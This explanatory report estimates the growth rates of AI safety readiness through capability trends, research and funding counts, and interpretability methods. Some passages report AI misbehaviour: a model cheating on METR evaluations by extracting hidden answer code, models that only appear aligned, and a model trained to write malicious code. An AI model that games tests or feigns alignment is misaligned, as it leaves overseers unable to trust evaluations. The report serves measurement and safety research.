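# Estimating How Fast AI Safety and AI Governance Become Ready

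## What readiness means and how its rate of improvement is estimated

AI safety is the technical work of preventing harm from AI systems. AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that constrain the people who build and use those systems. Readiness is how well the safety methods and rules available at a given date meet what the AI systems of that date require. Readiness can fall even in a year when every safety method improves, because newer AI systems may require more. It has no agreed unit, so anyone estimating how fast it changes has to pick something countable and argue that it represents readiness as a whole.

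The requirement rises with capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI language models in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* GPT-5 knows more and writes better than the much older GPT-2, but it may rank worse on safety because it can produce harmful material, such as help with weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot. The comparison fits a notional equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) take from general risk analysis in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*: Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A better filter lowers vulnerability, but a more capable model behind it raises the hazard, so a developer can improve its filter every year and still run more risk.

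Someone who asks whether AI safety is "ready" may want to know how ready it is now, how fast it is improving, or what level would be enough. Suppose a filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests last year and blocks 99% this year. The level is now 99%, and the rate of improvement is a tenfold drop in failures in a year. Whether 99% is enough depends on how many dangerous requests arrive and how much harm one can do if it gets through. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines, k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. They write that some number of nines is enough in many settings, but not for existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because there one failure is final. On that view, reliability against existential risks has to keep rising because no fixed level is ever enough.

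Most arguments about readiness mention interpretability, RLHF and the EU AI Act. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does. Developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, so they cannot tell from the design how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it. This concept is close to readiness for a single method.

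RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to behave as people prefer. Raters compare the model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the first model to score well. Barez and colleagues say this training is not robust against a model that only appears to share its developer's aims.

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Its requirements take effect in stages over several years.

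### What can stand for readiness

An indicator is a measurable quantity used as a proxy for readiness. Indicators differ in how directly they measure what matters, which is harm avoided.

| Kind of indicator | Technical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Researcher-weeks spent on safety | Staff of the office that enforces an AI law |
| Output | A published method for finding hidden behaviour in a model | A statute in force |
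| Performance | Hours of expert attack that a safeguard withstands | Share of inspected developers that meet the statute's duties |
| Outcome | Harm that the safeguard prevented | Harm that the statute prevented |

Inputs are the easiest measure of readiness to count, but also the easiest to misread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, as it hired new researchers and moved others from different work. Growth picked up after the company's response to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The rise reflects real effort, but the company may have increased that effort because it found itself less ready than it had thought.

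Performance indicators come closer to measuring readiness, but most of them are pass rates. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed tests with a score) and found that 79% reduce safety to the share of prompts on which a model passes or fails. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from the developer Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, the two categories made up 0.05% and 0.79% of queries. By this formula, the model would fail to refuse a harmful request in about one query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 650 for violence and extremism. (The paper prints a higher figure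 for violence, which does not follow from its formula.) Exposure therefore differs by a factor of about 140 between the two categories, although their refusal rates differ by 17 percentage points.

Researchers would like to measure outcomes, such as how much harm a safeguard or statute prevented, but they can't observe them directly. They have to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard or statute.

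### The arithmetic of a rate

Let an indicator have the value x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, with time in years. If it grows at a constant proportional rate, that rate is

r = ln(x₂/x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

and the doubling time is ln 2 / r, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Take an invented safeguard that withstands 10 hours of expert attack in January 2024 and 40 hours in January 2026. Then r = ln 4 / 2 = 0.69 per year, and the doubling time is one year.

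Suppose the testers in 2026 were less skilled than those in 2024, and the true second figure is 20 hours. The rate then falls to 0.35 and the doubling time rises to two years. If the 2026 testers were unusually skilled and the true figure is 80 hours, the rate is 1.04 and the doubling time is eight months. An error of up to a factor of two in one reading therefore allows any doubling time between eight months and two years. If the true figure was 20 hours in both years, there was no growth.

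A factor-of-two error in one of the two readings shifts r by ln 2 / (t₂ − t₁), however fast the quantity grows. Over ten years the shift is 0.07 per year, which hardly matters. Over six months it is 1.39 per year, which is larger than most rates one would hope to detect. An error that multiplies both readings by the same factor cancels out, so repeating the same crude test can give a better estimate of the rate than using two different excellent tests.

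The 77% rise in OpenAI's safety workweeks over eight months gives r = 0.86 per year and a doubling time of just under ten months. This estimate uses two data points, and an exponential curve passes through any two positive points, so the data can't show whether the growth was exponential.

The formula also needs a starting value above zero, so it gives no growth rate for a country that goes from no AI law to one. For quantities with a ceiling, the rate depends on whether one counts successes or failures, and either choice is correct. When the filter went from blocking 90% of requests to blocking 99% in one year, its successes grew at r = 0.10 per year and its failures shrank at 2.3 per year.

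### Time horizons

The best-known measure of growth in capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. It runs a model on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

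A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it works on them. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

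In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) recomputed the trend on a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models since 2024, with no interval given. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3.6, 7 or 17 a year, depending on the starting date.

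These rates are estimated from few data points. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, 11 of which had set a record. The new task suite alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to only the latest data point would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by about four days, so the task suite affects the trend more than this correction does.

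The top of the range is much less secure. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has too few tasks that the newest models fail. Estimates below 16 hours were already very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, as 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. David Rein, who works at METR, wrote that its staff are serious when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at 3 hours. The increase from 3 to 12 hours is two doublings in six months, which gives a doubling time of three months. If Claude Opus 4.6 is instead placed at 5 hours, the doubling time is eight months, and at 66 hours it is six weeks.

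Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR detects and scores runs that involve cheating.

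METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dated 20 November 2026, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months, and the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from The Information that put the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or a factor of ten per year. The 16-hour warning concerned the older suite, but the lengths of the added tasks are themselves estimates, so the 3.6-month figure should be treated as at least as uncertain as the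 earlier ones. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful.

Critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble work at all. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and it found that success drops substantially when people grade the whole result instead of leaving the grading to a program. Agents may do much worse on real work. By OpenAI's figures, its agents completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time near two or three hours, compared with a work week on METR's suite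 at about the same time.

A constant gap of that kind would not affect the growth rate, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is not constant. He says that the horizon at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But if he is right, METR's doubling time overstates how fast the requirement is rising, at least for risks that depend on long, messy, unsupervised work.

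### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the other common yardstick. A single benchmark is informative only for a while, since very weak models all score near zero and strong ones soon approach the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, therefore stitch many benchmarks into one scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the formula behind the index:

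score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Epoch finds the capabilities and difficulties that together best fit a large table of scores. If α_b is 1, a model that scores 88% has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% has a capability 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

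The zero point and unit size of Epoch's index are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch rescaled the index. A doubling time would be meaningless on such a scale, so people quote progress in points per year. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates: 14 points a year since late 2024, from Epoch, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025, from OpenAI's internal version of the index.

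Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. A further acceleration may have followed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate draws on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

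### Why a capability score cannot be taken from a safety score

Subtracting a capability measure from a safety measure doesn't give a meaningful gap when the two have different units, because the result depends on the units chosen. Suppose safety scores 60 out of 100 and a model has a time horizon of 4 hours. Safety is ahead by 56 if the horizon is measured in hours (60 minus 4), but behind by 180 if the same horizon is measured in minutes (60 minus 240).

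Converting both scores to a common range from 0 to 100 would hide this problem without fixing it. Subtraction makes sense only on a scale where each step is the same amount of the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. Ratios and doublings also need a true zero, as with kelvin. The essay on the missing y-axis argues that capability measures have neither equal steps nor a true zero. Hours have a true zero, but they are hours of human work, and nobody knows whether each extra hour adds the same amount of capability. If it did, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (a little over 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

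The choice of a logistic curve determines the size of the steps on the Epoch index, and other curves can also fit the same scores. According to the essay, this choice barely changes the broad trend, and the larger concern is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

Safety scores have similar limits. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. A safety score may also rise partly because a model has become more capable in general, since a model that understands requests better may refuse the right ones more often. Differential safety progress is the improvement beyond what general capability explains.

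Growth rates have the advantage that r is measured per year whatever the indicator, so one rate can be subtracted from another. If the hours of attack that safeguards withstand double every year while the time horizon doubles every four months, the rates are 0.69 and 2.08. The difference is a shortfall in readiness only if the hours withstood must double each time the horizon doubles. If they need to rise by only a quarter, the safeguards are keeping up, with a little to spare. Any method of combining indicators has to assume how much change in one corresponds to a given change in another.

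## Counts of safety papers, researchers and funding

Most estimates of how fast AI safety is growing start from counts of papers, staff or money. The broadest paper count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles released from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 312% over the period, to 4.12 times its starting value. That gives r = ln 4.12 / 5 = 0.28 per year, or growth of 33% a year and a doubling time of about two and a half years. This rate is based on only two data points, and growth was uneven, with ETO noting an especially big jump in 2023.

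A newer edition, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced, covers 2019 to 2024. In ETO's country table, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The same calculation on ETO's table for all AI research gives about 1.84 million, so safety made up about 3%. Growth over those years differs widely by country:

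| Authors' country | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Change in safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | × 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | × 1.5 |
| Germany | 139% | 43% | × 1.7 |
| China | 365% | 119% | × 2.1 |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | × 5.1 |

AI safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all five countries. The United States still produces the most safety articles but had the slowest growth, at about 11% a year. India's safety articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, although many of India's are recent and have had less time to be cited.

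ETO's editions can't be combined into a consistent yearly series. *The state of global AI safety research*, the edition for 2017 to 2022, includes about 30,000 articles. Each new edition drops the oldest year and adds a new one, and the next two include about 45,000 and 56,000 articles. With the 2,000 to 4,000 articles from each dropped year added back, the increases imply about 17,000 articles in 2023 and 15,000 in 2024. This apparent fall is unlikely to be real, because the totals are rounded, ETO revised its data between editions, and its sources take time to add the latest publications.

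### How the count is made, and what counts as safety

ETO's corpus holds records of over 280 million articles, too many for people to sort. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these and agreed with the staff on 75%. The staff then wrote 83 rough labelling rules, most of them based on keywords, venues or publication years, and trained a classifier on the labels they produced. In a test against human labels, people had also tagged 73.1% of the articles that the classifier tagged as safety (its precision), and the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that people had tagged (its recall).

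These errors nearly cancel in the total: 45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798 is about 41,000. They would not affect the growth rate if they were the same every year, but some of the labelling rules use the publication year as a clue, which could by itself make the count rise over time. Real growth was 25% a year if precision fell from 80% in 2018 to 60% in 2023, and 41% a year if precision rose from 60% to 80% over the same period.

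The corpus also leaves out unpublished work, which matters in a field where companies do much of the research. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, because it has little access to Chinese-language publications.

The definition of "safety" makes a larger difference to the count. ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real use, and calls this definition "broad by design". It covers the alignment of AI with human intentions, as well as bias in credit scoring and the robustness of image recognition to noisy pictures. It mostly leaves out public policy research, so the 45,000 articles are a poor measure of governance research.

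A narrower definition gives a much smaller field that grows much faster. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023. A language model sorted them by title and abstract and kept only work on misalignment and the dangers of frontier models, which came to 215 papers, or 0.9%. This definition excludes work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, doubling about every 11 months. The 2025 papers made up 6.1% of all those accepted that year.

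Some of this growth may reflect a change in vocabulary. A researcher who described a paper as "robustness" work in 2019 could have mentioned alignment in the abstract of a similar paper in 2025. The papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026, 657 were on interpretability and 26 were on policy and governance.

### How a field can quadruple and still be 2% of AI research

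Let S be the number of safety articles in a year and A the number of all AI articles. Safety's share is S/A, and it changes by

share₂ / share₁ = (S₂/S₁) / (A₂/A₁)

If S and A both quadruple, the share stays the same. Accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025, a factor of 4.5. If safety had only kept its share, the number of safety papers would have risen from 9 to 41.

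ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI safety research grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%. Safety's share of AI research therefore rose by a factor of 4.15 / 2.21 = 1.9, but ETO describes it as only 2% in both this edition and the next.

The 2% hides the change because it pools six years. If both quantities grew at a steady rate, the totals of 30,000 and 1.2 million articles imply roughly the following:

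| | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |
| 2017–2022 together | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | 2.5% |

Rounding can easily hide the near-doubling because the starting figure was so low. Even with that growth, the rest of the AI field added about 22 articles for each additional safety article.

All AI research may be the wrong comparison, since it includes medical imaging and factory robots. Articles on large language models, the technology behind current frontier models, grew by 886% (a factor of 9.9) from 2019 to 2024, while safety research by ETO's definition grew by a factor of 4.1 from 2018 to 2023. Safety research has therefore probably shrunk relative to the work closest to the systems that need to be made safe.

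### Researchers

Organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022, and about 100 people working on governance, policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the numbers were about 600 and 500. These estimates come from listing the organisations and judging from their websites how many people work on safety. The number of technical researchers grew by 26% a year between the two dates, while an exponential curve fitted to 2010 to 2025 gives 21%. The number of non-technical staff grew by 71% a year, although some of the largest organisations counted are public bodies, such as the European AI Office with 50 people.

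Individual entries can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. The list has 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where one member put the technical staff at about 18. It has 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The list omits people who do safety research at a university without belonging to a safety organisation.

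Developers don't publish their safety headcounts. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4%. Mint published the count in *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, its version of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

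Glass.ai counted broadly, including safety fellows on temporary contracts and people doing security work. It found 119 people at Anthropic, about three times the 40 in the website-based list from six months earlier. Anthropic told Olson that even 119 "materially understates" the true number, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said their figures were too low, but none of the three companies offered another. The count gives no growth rate because it covers only one date. OpenAI's own figures for safety workweeks do give one, but it depends on how the company classifies its work.

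### Funding

Funding has grown fastest. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Eleven philanthropic funders together gave roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and planned to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals exclude company and government spending, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another.

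Money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It also awarded a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation. A few grants of this size can change the yearly total by a quarter or more, even though they fund work that will continue for years. Some of the money will pay for computing time or higher salaries instead of additional researchers, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both.

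| Indicator | Dates | Readings | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles (ETO) | 2017–2022 | 2 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Safety articles (ETO) | 2018–2023 | 2 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2025 | 7 | 109% | 11 months |
| Technical safety staff | 2022–2025 | 2 | 26% | 3 years |
| Governance and other non-technical staff | 2022–2025 | 2 | 71% | 1.3 years |
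| Commitments by Coefficient Giving | 2024–2026 | 3 | 144% | 9 months |

Every safety input in the table outgrew AI research as a whole, though the figures cover different dates. How much faster they grew depends almost entirely on the indicator. For technical capacity, the staff figure is probably the better guide, because Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also names staff time as the main limit on its own grantmaking. If people are scarce, a sixfold rise in money over two years can't produce an equal rise in research.

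### From effort to usable methods

Counts of papers, researchers and funding are good evidence of how much attention a field gets and how much work it could do, but they don't measure what researchers achieve. Citations don't measure that either, though they suggest that other researchers take notice of safety work. The average safety article in ETO's 2018–2023 data had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

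Dividing the number of papers by the number of staff doesn't give results per researcher, because the two counts cover different people. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth in papers came from researchers who aren't on the staff lists.

Extra researchers may also add less than the ones before them. If two teams independently develop the same defence against an attack, the field gains one method from two papers. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that useful output is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Technical staff growth of 26% a year would then raise useful output by 26% a year if λ = 1, and by 12% if λ = 0.5. The input counts contain no information about λ, and AI systems that do part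 of the research would make staff numbers an even less reliable guide to output.

Safety projects also take time to produce methods that developers can use. If effort grows at rate r and a method takes L years to mature, the methods that become usable today were started when the field was e^(−rL) times its present size. If L is two years, the field was 57% of its present size when that work began, as measured by safety articles (r = 0.28). Measured by Coefficient Giving's commitments (r = 0.89), it was 17%. With the same two-year delay, a safety method that reaches developers in late 2026 would come from work begun in the year Coefficient Giving committed $168 million, and the first results of its billion-dollar year would arrive in 2028. If the time horizon of frontier models keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in those two years.

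## Interpretability: growth in scale, and tests on models with planted behaviours

Interpretability accounts for more than a quarter of the safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, so if growing research effort has produced usable safety methods anywhere, it should have done so here. Output indicators include the size of the models researchers have analysed and the number of components they have found in them. A performance indicator is whether interpretability tools help someone find a fault that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

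### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, called the activation, which its layers update one after another. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list. It does this by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since the same mixing can arise in networks with enough numbers to give each concept its own.

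A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. An encoder turns each activation h, a list of d numbers, into a list z that is typically 2 to 16 times as long and has few entries above zero. A decoder holds one direction for every entry of z. It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h:

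z = σ(W_in h + b_in), ĥ = W_out z

Here W_in, b_in and W_out are learned numbers, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the learned numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the entries of z, where λ is a weight that the researchers choose.

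Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three feature directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of (1, 0) plus four of (0, 1) reproduce h exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five units of (0.6, 0.8) also do so, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the description that uses one feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strongly the feature is present. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest at 4.5 units instead of 5, because the reduction adds 0.25 in reconstruction error but removes 0.5 in penalty. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

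Each entry of z is a feature, which starts without a label. To label it, a person or another language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Researchers can then test the label by turning the feature off or up and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Circuit tracing

A dictionary of features for one layer shows which features are present there, but not how the model got from one layer to the next. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which transforms each token's activation separately. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but is trained to predict the blocks' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing its input. A feature that it reads at layer 5 can contribute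 directly to the outputs of layer 5 and every later layer, so the explanation doesn't need a new copy of the feature at each layer.

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model, in which much of the computation runs through labelled features. To trace how the original model answered a particular prompt, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its activations.
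2. They run the replacement model with these values fixed, and at each layer they add a correction for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the small contributions and group what is left into an attribution graph that a person can read.

The corrections make the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Without the corrections, and with every MLP block replaced, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. That test used an 18-layer model, small by current standards, and short passages like those the transcoder had trained on. Barez and colleagues add that fidelity is lower on complex reasoning and arithmetic than on factual recall. The graph also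 treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

The method gets expensive quickly. A transcoder for a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders. If it has e times as many features per layer as the activation has numbers, its parameter count is

N = (e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

A standard language model has roughly 12Ld² parameters, so the transcoder is about e(L + 3)/24 times as large as the model it explains. With e = 32, it is about 57 times as large for a 40-layer model and 111 times as large for an 80-layer one. Training the transcoder for Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, took about 3,844 hours of computing on H100 chips. Barez and colleagues say that scaling the method to frontier models is intractable for now.

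### Turning activations into words

Feature lists and attribution graphs still need an expert to interpret them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Several newer methods produce ordinary language instead.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its training follows an earlier method, LatentQA. Researchers give the target model an instruction, for example to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris, and record the activation at the end of the instruction. That activation, a question about how the assistant writes its replies, and the correct answer form one training example. After training on many such examples, the oracle can answer new questions about activations from new text.

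However, the oracle's answer might be a guess. The oracle could work out from the activation roughly what text the target model had read, then infer how any model would interpret that text. Barez and colleagues describe failures of this kind as severe and common. They cite Li and colleagues (2026), who showed that someone can pass the standard tests for such tools without access to the target's activations.

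*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need prepared questions and answers. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the second activation resemble the first. Sparse autoencoders are also judged on how well they reconstruct activations, but they use a sparse list where this method uses a paragraph of text. Training rewards a description for being useful to the second model, which doesn't guarantee that it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions still read as plausible and, by their measures, become more informative during training.

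The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers presented in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs no second language model. They calculate how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. They average this effect over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. The reading for an activation h is then

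softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the model's table for turning a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in any one context.

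When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". It is much easier to see that such words matter when, as here, the researchers already know what the model has learned. The researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

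### What has grown since 2023

| Date | Work | Model studied | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | A one-layer language model | Features easier to interpret than single neurons |
| Mid-2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model | Millions of features |
| 2025 | Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model | A replacement model that agreed with the original on about 50% of prompts |
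| May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude | Written descriptions of activations |
| July 2026 | *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ranked lists of words for activations at each layer |

Researchers moved from a one-layer model to a commercial one in less than a year, which is a real engineering advance. Later rows in the table cover different methods and quantities, so the table doesn't yield a single growth rate.

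A growth rate for the number of features would mean little even if every row gave that number, because researchers set it before training when they choose the length of z. Making z 16 times as long as the activation, instead of 4 times, produces four times as many features from the same model. The larger dictionary is sometimes more informative, as when a feature for "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a feature can also split into several that respond to particular spellings and not to meaning.

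Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder's dictionary are dead, meaning that they never or almost never become active. When researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features recur. If a dictionary has a million features, half are dead, and half of the rest fail to recur, a second team could confirm only 250,000. Common and clear features recur most reliably, while rare ones vary a lot. This is a problem for safety because a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances may depend on rare features.

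Features can also fail to activate on cases their labels cover. In one example, a feature for words that start with S stays inactive on the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" activates instead. A monitor that relied on a feature labelled "deception" could miss some cases of deception in the same way, without any sign of error.

### Reconstruction, completeness and causal use

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well the language model works when they replace its activations with the reconstructed ones. Barez and colleagues define the share of performance recovered as

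LR = (L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

L is the model's average prediction error on text, and "ablated" means the researchers have wiped out the activations. Suppose the error is 2.0 for the original model, 10.0 with the activations wiped out and 2.4 with reconstructed activations. Then LR is 95%. But if the error is measured in the usual way, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, an increase of 0.4 means this probability has fallen by a third on average (e^(−0.4) = 0.67). The score also depends on the ablated error. If that were 6.0 instead of 10.0, the same dictionary would score 90%.

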